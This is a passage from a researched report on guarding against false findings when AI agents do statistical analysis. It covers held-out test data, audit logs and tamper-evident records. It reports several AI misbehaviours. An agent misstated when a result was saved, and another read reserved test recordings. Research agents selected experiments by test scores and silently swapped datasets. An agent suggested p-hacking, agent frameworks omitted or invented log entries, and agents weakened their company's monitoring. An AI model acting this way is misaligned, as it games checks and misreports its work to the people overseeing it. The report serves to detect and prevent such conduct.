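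A preregistered limit on "cannot tell" answers did protect the same analysis from a worse error. In a first attempt, the rating model lacked the evidence it needed for most of the caught faults and answered "cannot tell" for 42 of them. The limit excluded the result of that attempt, a difference of 54.2 points.

The repository's history showed that the stated order of events was false, because Claude had saved the result there the day before. If Claude had computed the difference without saving it, the registration would have looked sound.

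### Controlling access to the data

The gap closes if the analyst can't get the data until the plan is in place. A data holder could release the outcomes only after receiving a plan, and keep a record of everyone who had access. The plan's date would show that the analyst wrote it before seeing the results.

*CONFIRM* does something similar within one system, using software that locks the plan before reading any outcome data. If a claim fails and the agent searches for a better analysis, the software withholds a separate holdout set until the new plan and the final count of tests are fixed. But whoever runs the system also has the data, so outsiders must trust that nobody analysed it elsewhere first. An independent party could give that assurance if it held the only copy of the data.

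Even an independent holder of the data can't control what a model learned in training. An agent may know something about the results of a well-known dataset before anyone gives it the file, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's mentions of Card and Krueger's paper suggest. For a plan to be blind, the data would have to be new to the model as well as withheld from it.

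## The case for keeping test data with a third party

Under sequestration, a custodian holds the test data and the analyst can search the rest freely. This relies on the fact that neither a researcher nor an AI agent can fit an analysis to data they have never had, whereas either can write a plan and then ignore it.

### A written rule and the code that broke it

Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes what can happen when the agent has all the data and only an instruction protects the test set. An autonomous program built on language models was learning to recognise songs from live recordings of the band Goose. Meiklejohn told it to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had paired the recordings and then split the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both training and test pairs, and correcting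 the split lowered the score.

A second attempt began with a written method that reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A data file labeled the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them. This is one account of one project, so we can't infer from it how often agents break such rules. It is still a useful warning, because the written rules were sensible and the first report looked sound even though the code leaked test data.

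### Why held-back data give a fair test

Suppose a custodian splits a dataset at random into an exploration set E, which the analyst receives, and a holdout H, which the analyst does not. The analyst searches E in any way and settles on the analysis choices φ(E). If the claimed effect does not exist, a sound test on the holdout satisfies

P( p(H; φ(E)) ≤ 0.05 | E ) = 0.05.

The analyst's choices depend on the exploration data, E, but not on the held-out data, H, so for the test on H they are as fixed as those in a preregistered plan. This is true even if the analyst tried ten thousand specifications on E. In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect 98% of the time. If a custodian had held back half of each trial's participants and tested each finding once on them, only about 5% of the findings would have passed.

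Sequestering the test data allows the exploration that a strict preregistered plan forbids, and nobody has to count the analyses. However, the analyst must learn nothing about the held-out data before the test, and repeated tests on the same data gradually weaken the protection.

### How a custodian runs the test

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection of scans founded in 2020 to support AI research on COVID-19, has one of the best-documented custody arrangements. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chooses which scans to hold back. As each batch arrives, MIDRC releases about 80% to the public and sequesters about 20%. It groups patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then divides each group at random. All of a patient's scans go to the same side,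 including any that arrive later, which prevents the kind of overlap that spoiled Meiklejohn's first test.

MIDRC stores the sequestered scans itself. In January 2023, it reported that it had released about 105,000 imaging studies and set aside about 20,000 for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use in validating products (MIDRC, 2023).

Some custodians give the analyst the test images without the answers and ask for predictions. Others ask for the program in a container, a package with everything the program needs to run, so that the analyst never sees the images either. The custodian then runs the program and calculates the score.

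The custodian also decides how much to reveal. According to Baughan and colleagues, MIDRC draws a test sample suited to each task from the sequestered pool and reports only summary performance. If developers saw the results for each case, they would know which answers the program got wrong and could adjust it to fix those cases without improving it on new patients.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter standard, the "golden sample". Only an independent evaluator holds this test data and never publishes it, even after the test.

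### Contests and testing services

MIDRC ran a contest in 2023 in which AI programs scored the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Armato, Drukker and colleagues (2025) report in *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* that entrants could train on 2,079 public X-rays and any other data they had. They could then submit up to three programs in containers, which the organisers ran on 814 X-rays that were not yet public. Entrants learned their test scores only after the contest closed.

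The nine ranked programs' agreement with the reference scores ranged from 0.739 to 0.885, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The reference scores were themselves uncertain, because the three radiologists who scored each X-ray agreed with one another at only 0.68 to 0.74. Hiding the test X-rays stopped entrants from fitting their programs to them, but it could not make the reference scores more accurate.

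The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years, tests predictions of how proteins fold. The organisers use proteins whose structures are not yet public. Entrants receive the sequence of each protein's building blocks and submit a predicted structure, which independent assessors compare with the one found by experiment. For the 2026 round, the organisers scheduled the release of proteins from late April to the end of July, with modelling to end a month later.

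CASP can also provide convincing evidence of success. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants in the 2024 round did not miss the overall fold of any single-protein target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, call this part of the problem largely solved. A sceptic can't easily attribute such results to overfitting, because entrants made their predictions before they could look up the answers.

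The DREAM challenges, a long-running series of biomedical contests, have also had entrants submit programs to run on data they could not download. In a mammography challenge in 2016 and 2017, no single program outperformed radiologists. For data that hospitals cannot pool, the AI industry consortium MLCommons offers a variant, MedPerf, which sends the packaged program to each data holder for testing.

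Yale's YODA project, a neutral custodian, decides whether researchers may use clinical trial data from companies such as Johnson & Johnson, so the companies do not control who checks their results. Researchers submit a proposal and, if YODA approves it, analyse the data on a secure platform. Unlike with a holdout, the researchers see the data, but their proposal can show that they had a plan before they had access.

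The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a broader service in 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST takes original datasets from one group of participants and AI models from another, and tests the models on the data in its own closed environment. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. Data owners learn how well leading models perform on their data without sharing it with the developers.

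### A vault at the journal

These services mostly test prediction programs. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose a similar arrangement for ordinary scientific claims, with journals holding the data. Researchers would give a journal part of their data without looking at it and explore the rest. They would then submit hypotheses one at a time, each with a statistical test, and the journal would tell them only whether each passed or failed.

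The journal has to withhold even the p-value, because exact results would help researchers build a false finding. Suppose the holdout contains 1,000 people and 100 traits that are unrelated to each other and to income. If the journal reported each trait's exact correlation with income, all would be close to zero, some slightly positive and some slightly negative. A researcher could then flip the signs of the negatively correlated traits and add all 100 together. In the holdout, the total would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with income and a p-value far below one in a billion. If the journal had answered only "fail" each time, the researcher would not have known which traits to flip.

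Single-bit answers also make the error rate easy to calculate. Suppose the researcher stops at the first pass. Before each new submission, the only thing the journal can have said is that every earlier hypothesis failed. The researcher could have imagined that answer without asking, so the holdout has no influence on which hypotheses come next. The submissions therefore amount to a list fixed in advance. If the researcher submits at most s hypotheses and each test has a false positive rate of p, then

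P(at least one false pass) ≤ s × p.

To allow 100 submissions at an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the journal would require p ≤ 0.0005 for each. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the holdout would need only about 2.4 times as many people as for a single test at 0.05, or about 3.7 times as many for 10,000 submissions. If the researcher continues until k hypotheses pass, the bound on the false-positive rate grows to s^k × p, where s is the number of submissions, so the method suits researchers who want one or a few findings.

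The journal counts the submissions itself, so it doesn't rely on the researcher's tally. It must still trust that researchers who collected the data did not look at the holdout before handing it over. A time-stamped plan has the same weakness.

Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest a version that largely avoids this problem. A group collecting a large dataset for others to use, such as one linking genes to disease, would give journals a portion before publishing the rest. Journals would check each paper on that portion after normal peer review. The outside researchers who write most of the papers would never have had access to it. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove these guarantees mathematically but do not try the scheme at a real journal.

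### Separating an agent from the test data

Sargsyan builds the separation into the software that runs an AI agent. Before the agent writes any code, the system generates a harness, which is a fixed program that the agent's code must fit into. The harness passes the agent's code a copy of the exploration data and gets back a trained model. It loads the validation file only after that, then runs a statistical test from a library that the agent did not write. The agent's code never receives the path to the validation file. In Meiklejohn's project, by contrast, the program could open the reserved recordings at any time.

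Sargsyan demonstrated the harness on a program that classifies wines. The system started with five ideas for improving it, and GPT-4o rewrote the code to fit the harness. The results can still be misleading. Sargsyan notes that the agent could choose an artificially weak model for comparison, so that any change looked like an improvement. The agent also writes the function that scores each model on the validation data, and a faulty function could distort the comparison. The harness restrains only the agent, because whoever operates the system has both files.

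A good score on sealed data also leaves open whether the agent's research produced the result. An agent might run 87 experiments and report a program that it could have written from public material alone. The Discovery Certification Protocol, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, tests for this with three gates:

| Gate | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
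| 1 | Score the result on sealed data | A useful improvement over a baseline |
| 2 | Give fresh agents the same model, starting information, budget and web pages, but none of the first agent's measurements | No fresh agent matches the result, within a small tolerance |
| 3 (optional) | Compare agents that receive true measurements with agents that receive uninformative messages | True measurements clearly help |

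Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to public datasets on yacht hulls and radar signals. For each dataset, four on-or-off choices about how to build a prediction program gave 16 combinations. The agent started with the performance of two combinations, measured eight more and predicted the other six. Its completed table scored 0.77 for yachts and 0.66 for radar, where 1 means it captured the effect of every choice exactly. Fresh agents made 96 attempts on each dataset and never came within the allowed 0.05 of these scores, reaching at best 0.46 for yachts and 0.42 for radar.

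Success may still be possible after 96 failed attempts. If a fresh agent succeeds with probability q, all 96 attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^96. This equals 1% when q = 0.0468, so the protocol reports 0.0468 as an upper bound on q with 99% confidence. If q were 1%, all 96 attempts would still fail about 38% of the time.

The fresh agents' failure is not very surprising, because the evaluator copied the first agent's eight measurements into its table, while the fresh agents had only the original two. Gate 3 was inconclusive for both datasets. Ning and colleagues also ran the audits themselves. They issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority to hold the sealed test. Cost need not be an obstacle, at least for small tasks, since two other audits in the paper cost about $54 and $61 for 419 and 504 agent sessions.

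### Test data that the model has already read

Withholding test data, like preregistering a plan, is not enough if the model already learned about the data in training, and no harness can remove that knowledge. Cioppa and colleagues warn that published test data can end up in training data and inflate later scores. The wine, yacht and radar datasets had been public for years before these experiments, so hiding the files did not guarantee that their contents were new to the model.

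Gate 2 of the Discovery Certification Protocol partly checks whether the first agent simply recalled the answer. The fresh agents use the same model, so they would probably produce the answer too if the model could recall it. Their failure to do so suggests that recall alone was not enough, although memory could still have helped the first agent interpret its measurements.

A custodian can avoid the problem by using data that have never been public, as NIST intends to do. The custodian then needs to run the model on its own computers, because using the developer's online service would send the developer the test data.

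The alternative is to use data newer than the model, as CASP does with new protein structures. Cioppa and colleagues describe a "sealed exam", proposed by Cruz and Aji, in which entrants submit their finished systems before an independent party reveals the tasks. The organisers then publish the tasks so that others can check the scores, accepting that later models may train on them. Meiklejohn found the same limit with concerts. Each new show provided evidence that no earlier version of the program could have seen, but it could be used this way only once.

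Much historical research can use neither sequestered data nor newly collected data. For example, no custodian can now sequester Card and Krueger's restaurant survey, and nobody can collect new data on how those restaurants responded to a higher minimum wage in the 1990s.

### What custody costs

The most direct drawback is a smaller sample for each stage of the study. Suppose a dataset is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level. If a custodian holds back half of it, a test on that half has about a 51% chance of detecting the same effect. With a fifth held back, as at MIDRC, the chance falls to about 24%. The exploration set is smaller too, so the analyst may never notice the effect. The smaller samples matter little for a collection of 100,000 scans but could rule out sequestration for a survey of 410 restaurants.

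Custodians also need money and staff. Armato and colleagues relied on 22 volunteer radiologists to score the X-rays, and say that running the entrants' programs burdened the organisers with computing work. The organisers left out 256 of the 1,267 X-rays that three radiologists had each scored for the contest, to get the mix of patients they wanted.

Funding can also raise doubts about a custodian's independence. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), CASP's co-founder John Moult told the news site STAT in July 2025 that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about a year. DeepMind develops AlphaFold, which many CASP entrants use. The gift isn't evidence of bias, but outsiders have to rely on the custodian's honesty because they can't see the data. Cioppa and colleagues accept that permanent secrecy prevents independent researchers from verifying the scores.

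A holdout can also represent the wrong population. In a sample of 5,000 MIDRC patients, only 17 were American Indian or Alaska Native, so a 20% holdout would contain three or four. Baughan and colleagues found that, for groups this small, their careful sorting balanced the holdout and the remaining data no better than a simple random split. In the X-ray contest, the organisers matched the test set to Americans with COVID-19, but Armato and colleagues say hospital patients might have better represented the people who get such X-rays. The mix of patients affects the score. About a quarter of the test X-rays showed no sign of disease in the lungs, and without them the winner's score fell from 0.885 to 0.851.

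A random holdout also doesn't correct a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If the places that raised their minimum wage were already losing jobs for another reason, the held-back places would show the same misleading pattern, and the false claim that the increases caused the job losses would pass the test.

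## The case for recording every analysis attempted

It is too late to sequester Card and Krueger's restaurant survey or write a blind analysis plan for it, but an analyst can still record every analysis they run on it. An audit log works on data of any age because it lets the analyst use all the data and change direction at any point, as long as they record each attempt.

Recording every analysis suits open-ended work. When Meta's agent investigated why a metric was behaving oddly, nobody could have listed its queries beforehand, but software could record each one as it ran. A log also gives readers a count of the tests that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports, which were all readers had in the simulated employment trials.

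Few researchers have kept such records by hand. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, suggest that the main obstacle was the work required of each researcher, who got neither money nor credit for it, and that software which already writes the analysis can write the record too. They did not measure either claim. The recording itself takes little time. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is designed to add less than a millisecond per event, so a thousand events would add under a second to a 15-minute run like those of Miao and colleagues. Designing a rigorous system can take much longer. Zhou and Yu needed seven rounds of review before they could set the starting point for their formal observations.

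### What an entry should hold

An entry should let another person rerun the analysis and see why the analyst moved on to the next one. For one regression on the restaurant survey, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Data version | A fingerprint of the exact file, taken after the analyst removed closed restaurants |
| Code | The full script and the versions of the software it used |
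| Prompt | The request and instructions the agent was working from |
| Model | The exact model version and its settings |
| Output | The estimate, interval and p-value, or the error message if the run failed |
| Reason for the next step | "Estimate too imprecise, so try full-time-equivalent staff" |

The last field can show that a choice followed from a result, which a list of analyses alone would not. It is also the least trustworthy field, because the agent supplies it. GPT-6-Luna's explanation of its think tank analysis, for example, turned out to be unreliable.

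A raw transcript may contain all six items, but they are scattered among everything else the agent wrote. Daley and colleagues found that free-form reports varied in structure from run to run, which made it hard to compare them or to notice that something was missing. Their agent now uses a template for any analysis it shares. The software blocks the report if a section is empty or if a table doesn't link to the output of tested analysis code.

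A fixed format also lets researchers compare how agents work. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) published 558 records of AI models attempting scientific tasks in fields such as drug discovery and genomics, at a total cost of about $340. Each step has the same nine fields, including the model's reasoning, the tool it called, any error, and whatever prompted a change of strategy. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar success rates when judged by their final answers, from 84% to 89%, but Claude averaged 2.5 errors per task and GPT-5.4 only 0.08.

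That gap doesn't mean Claude is the worse scientist. The figures count explicit failures, such as a crashed tool call, and Claude attempted more complicated tasks with its tools. Bansal and Balaji looked for reasoning errors by searching for phrases like "let me correct", so their search would find no errors in a model that never noticed its mistakes.

### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran the most direct test of whether logs help a reviewer, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research project from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task to make sure that it was not in either system's training data. In this task, a program is given a row of coloured shapes and must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, for example that the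 row has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

Both systems run several experiments and score them to decide which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores, as it should at this stage, would have kept choosing the same experiment.

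Both systems used test scores to choose which experiment to report. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and in 49% it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which it had never done before. A reader of the finished paper would not see how the experiment was chosen and would mistake the test score for an independent check.

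Luo and colleagues looked for three other faults and found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated, and did not always report this in the papers. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy on tests in which 20% or 30% of the labels were meant to be wrong. The same system chose easy datasets 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took whichever datasets came first in the list, and its choice of performance measures also depended on their order, which suggests carelessness rather than a search for a flattering result.

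The researchers then used an AI auditor, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had it. The auditor was given either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
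| Choosing favourable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5% | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% | 78.3% | 30% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code improved its detection of each type of fault. For selection on test results, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

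An accuracy of 74% is still too low to reject papers automatically. Suppose one paper in ten has a given fault. Among 100 papers, the auditor would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would have the fault. The flags would be good enough for choosing which papers a person should examine closely. A newer model might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

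The experiment may also somewhat overstate how useful logs are. Faults such as leakage were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match, which meant the evidence was always there to find. The auditor also received the logs and code together, and the comparison has no separate score for either. Even so, the result supports their recommendation that journals require both logs and code for research that AI systems conduct on their own.

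### Running code where the records are

A log that researchers submit may omit some runs. An institution that controls access to the data can record them all, because every analysis has to pass through it. Trusted research environments already work this way with medical records. They are secure platforms where researchers analyse sensitive data remotely and take away only checked results.

In a typical environment, researchers log in to a remote desktop and can browse the records. OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed in response to COVID-19, covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of people in England but does not let researchers browse them. In *OpenSAFELY*, Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe how the platform generates dummy data with the same structure as the real records but without their relationships. Researchers write and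 debug their code on the dummy data, upload it to the code-hosting site GitHub and submit it. The platform runs the code inside the data centre and shows researchers only summary results. At least two trained people check any table or graph before it leaves the platform, according to the Bennett Institute (2025).

Researchers can run code on the real records only through OpenSAFELY, so it can publish a log of every run, with the time and the name of the person who requested it. The code may stay private while a study is in progress, but researchers must publish it when they share their results, or within 12 months of first running it on real data.

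DataSHIELD, an older open-source system for analysing data held at several institutions, also keeps the records where they are but gives analysts more freedom. They type commands in the programming language R, each institution's server runs them on its own records, and the servers return summaries that pass automatic privacy checks. Much as in an ordinary statistics session, analysts see each result before choosing the next command. Institutions can log the commands, but there is no central public list of them. DataSHIELD therefore protects patients' privacy but doesn't let outsiders see whether an analyst kept trying analyses until one gave a significant result.

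OpenSAFELY's approach doesn't stop such a search either, since researchers can look at real results, revise their code and submit it again. Its public log shows many repeated submissions. OpenSAFELY's *Event log* lists 25 requests from 4 to 12 September 2025, of which 13 succeeded, meaning only that the code ran, 11 failed and one was still running. A University of Bristol request for 904 jobs failed after one job on 9 September, and three days later a request for 896 jobs was running in the same workspace. This looks like ordinary debugging, but a reader would need to see the code to be sure. A job may prepare data, draw a graph or run many tests, so the number of jobs doesn't show how many hypotheses were tested. The log is also long. Request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had passed 26,300 by June 2026.

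OpenSAFELY project pages have a place for the date on which a project's code first ran, which anyone can fairly easily compare with the date of a registered plan. If the plan came first, the researchers wrote it before they had seen any results from the platform. A time stamp on the plan alone can't show this. The check fails only if the researchers had already analysed the same patients elsewhere.

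It is much harder to say whether the log has made findings more reliable. Nab and colleagues say that it discourages data dredging (searching exhaustively for significant results), but they don't test this. They did check code sharing, and all 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers they found on PubMed in January 2024 shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical papers in a recent review. Their questions for future research concern working practices and efficiency, not false findings. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of false findings between OpenSAFELY and other platforms.

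Records of what leaves a secure environment can also test public claims. In November 2026, the privacy campaign group medConfidential used them to question claims about an AI model trained on patient records in a different environment, run by NHS England. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group argues that the team training the model had not asked for any results to be checked for release before the project was paused, and therefore asks what the team's earlier announcements of success were based on. This is one side of a dispute, but outsiders could raise the question only because the environment controls and records its outputs.

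### Recording hypotheses and decisions

A complete list of analyses may still leave readers unsure what the analyst was trying to find out. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a log organised by hypothesis, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step, and the software permanently records every change. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or more and as refuted at 0.2 or less. The agent must shelve any hypothesis it can't test further and give a reason.

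In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 investigated which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. It registered 16 hypotheses and left none open. Its stated belief in one fell from 0.35 to 0.16, where the hypothesis was marked as refuted, and a reader can trace the evidence behind the change. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three such runs with three by an agent that had the same model and computing tools but no protocol. The second agent spent 83% of its steps on tests. It spent none on updating a stated belief, partly because only the first agent had a tool for recording beliefs.

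The protocol makes an agent's reasoning visible but does not make it impartial, because the agent chooses its own tests and assesses its own evidence. Across three research questions, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right from the start or may have tested its favoured hypotheses too leniently.

A simpler idea is to record only the important decisions. Many journals ask researchers to disclose AI use. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that disclosure alone doesn't tell readers which choices the AI shaped. He proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices, including the choice of what to study. Such a record would be much easier to read than a full log.

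A decision record that researchers write themselves still depends on their honesty. Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that nobody can enforce disclosure rules, so dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box unticked and only honest ones have to explain themselves. A researcher could leave an awkward decision out of a record just as easily. Trattner's proposal would help most if software also kept a full log, so that sceptical readers could check the record against it.

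### Logs too long to read

An agent that runs 300 tests leaves a log that few reviewers would read in full. Structured entries let a reader sort them by outcome or list every analysis that used a particular sample. Another agent can also read the whole log, as the auditor did for Luo and colleagues.

Daley and colleagues use this approach at Meta. In some sessions, their agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from days with unfavourable results. Some users had invited it. One asked whether the treatment had a significant effect in any seven-day period. Another said that removing a certain date could make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

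Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for three warning signs: searching across metrics or time windows for significance, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending an experiment once its results are known. Under the audit, a wide search is acceptable for debugging but not for a launch decision, so the auditor needs to see the user's request as well as the analysis. The code for dropping a day's data may look the same whether a sensor failed or the numbers were disappointing. They don't report how many cases the audit catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

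### Making later changes visible

Researchers could also tidy a log before anyone else sees it. The usual protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let users edit or delete old ones. Software can also link the entries in a chain of hashes, or fingerprints. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that computes the fingerprint, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ),

starting from a fixed value h₀. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, and so on all the earlier entries. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) works this way, and its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

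Suppose an analyst runs three analyses with p-values of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.03, then deletes the first two entries from the log. This breaks the chain, because the third fingerprint was computed from the second. But an analyst who controls the whole log could start again from h₀, enter only the third analysis and produce a valid chain of one entry. Removing entries from the end is even easier. As *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short.

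Someone else, such as a journal, can prevent this by holding the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If the journal had received h₃ and the number three on the day of the last analysis, neither trick would work. Zhou and Yu ran into this problem in one version of their own system. The last entry had no such anchor, and both of their audits still passed after a single byte of it was changed. They added a checkpoint to protect the end of the chain.

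### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only what reaches the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log, and it can omit or invent content. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave one coding agent's software a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

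Omissions also happen by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, dropped some of the model's replies from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When a reply contained several action requests, the program rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In a statistical study, a missing reply could contain an analysis the agent had proposed.

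Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each. The AI reader that was best at telling them apart from the originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. It worked far better to log the traffic between the agent's software and the model separately, outside that software's control, and compare the two records. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

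An agent with enough access might also interfere with its log directly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. An agent should therefore have no permission to change the log or switch off the software that writes it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines how an auditor could test researchers' claim that their log contains every analysis they ran. One authenticated run missing from the log would disprove the claim. To support it, the auditor needs a separate record that every run had to pass through, and must check that each run in either the log or the record also appears in the other. Without that record, the auditor cannot determine whether the log is complete, however well the researchers have sealed it.

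OpenSAFELY can supply such a record for its patient data because it runs every analysis itself. A company that provides an AI model could supply a partial record by keeping its own copy of each request, but this would miss any analysis run with another model or by hand. Anyone can work on a private copy of a public dataset like the restaurant survey, so a log can prove that the researchers ran at least the analyses it lists, but not that they ran no others.

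## The case against relying on plans and logs

A binding plan and a complete log show how researchers reached a result. Critics argue that this is a poor guide to whether the result is true or worth knowing, and that plans suit only some kinds of research.

### Plans and weak theories

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject the arguments that preregistration solves statistical problems such as multiplicity and that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. In their view, a test is informative only if its statistical model closely matches the theory, and a plan does not improve a poor match.

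The psychologist Greg Francis, quoted in Gelman's *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), asked what a successful prediction would prove if it came from a coin flip. Suppose the minimum wage changes employment, and a study is large enough to detect the effect nearly every time. A researcher who flips a coin to choose between "up" and "down" and registers that prediction will be right half the time. The p-value would be valid, but a correct prediction would not be evidence for whatever theory the researcher attached to it.

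Some theories are also so flexible that a failed test doesn't rule them out. In Gelman and Loken's mathematics example, an effect among only men or only women would have fitted the theory. A plan could have committed the researchers to testing men, but if that test had failed, they could have kept the theory and registered a test on women. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, think such flexible theories explain psychology's replication problems better than the blurring of exploratory and confirmatory research does.

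Defenders of preregistration accept much of this. In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, Wagenmakers agreed with almost all of the critics' main arguments but defended preregistration as a pragmatic tool against bias, since real theories seldom dictate the analysis. Donkin and Szollosi replied in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they meant only that preregistration is not diagnostic of good science, a much weaker claim than the one in their original title, that it is redundant. Although the agents in the simulated employment trials had no theory to test, a plan would still have prevented most of their false positives.

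Writing a plan may also improve a researcher's thinking. In *Why I like preregistration*, Gelman (2025) gives reasons unrelated to p-values. Writing a plan means imagining a world with plausible effects, simulating data from it and trying out the analysis on those data. This is one statistician's experience, but planning this way could expose a weak design before anyone collects data.

### Valid tests chosen after seeing the data

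*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, by Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), argues that the line between confirmatory and exploratory work has no clear statistical basis. "Confirmatory" might mean that a test is formal, that it is preregistered or that it keeps its stated error rate, and these definitions conflict. It can also be valid to use data twice. The ordinary t-test, for example, uses the same sample to estimate both the mean and the spread, and its formula allows for this.

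Preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test, as Devezer and colleagues showed by simulating a million comparisons between two populations that did not differ. In one procedure, the analyst looked at the data, predicted that the group with the larger median was truly larger, and adjusted the calculation for having looked. This gave false positives at the stated rate. Without the adjustment, the rate doubled, for example from 5% to 10%. A preregistered test could also exceed its stated rate if the plan wrongly assumed that the data followed a normal distribution.

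Wagenmakers disputes part of this in *The torture of straw men*, arguing that statistics can distinguish data-dredging from foresight. In practice, the adjustment also requires the analyst to know exactly how the choice of test depended on the data. In the simulation, that choice followed a one-line rule, which the computer applied to every dataset. An agent that runs 300 tests, each prompted by the last, follows no rule that anyone could write down. Analysts can estimate how its choices respond to results by rerunning it on altered data, but using a fixed plan or fresh data is usually simpler.

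### Severe tests and changed plans

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on logical grounds. Evidence for many research reforms is thin, and Lakens (2024) prefers that researchers give a coherent reason for preregistering. His own reason draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the claim would probably have failed that test had it been false. When there is no effect, a single registered test at the 5% level gives a nonsignificant result 95% of the time, whereas GPT-6-Luna's search in the simulated trials did so only 2% of the time. Both could produce the same p-value, and a plan helps readers tell which kind of test produced it.

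Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, objects that Karl Popper, whom defenders also cite, measured severity differently:

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. If a theory gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and background knowledge gives it 0.1, the severity is 9, whether the researcher predicted the outcome or found it after a long search. This is correct as far as it goes, but it takes the reported evidence at face value. If an agent would have reported any of several hundred possible effects, a fuller description of the evidence is "at least one of them looked significant". Background knowledge already makes that nearly certain, so the severity falls to about 1.

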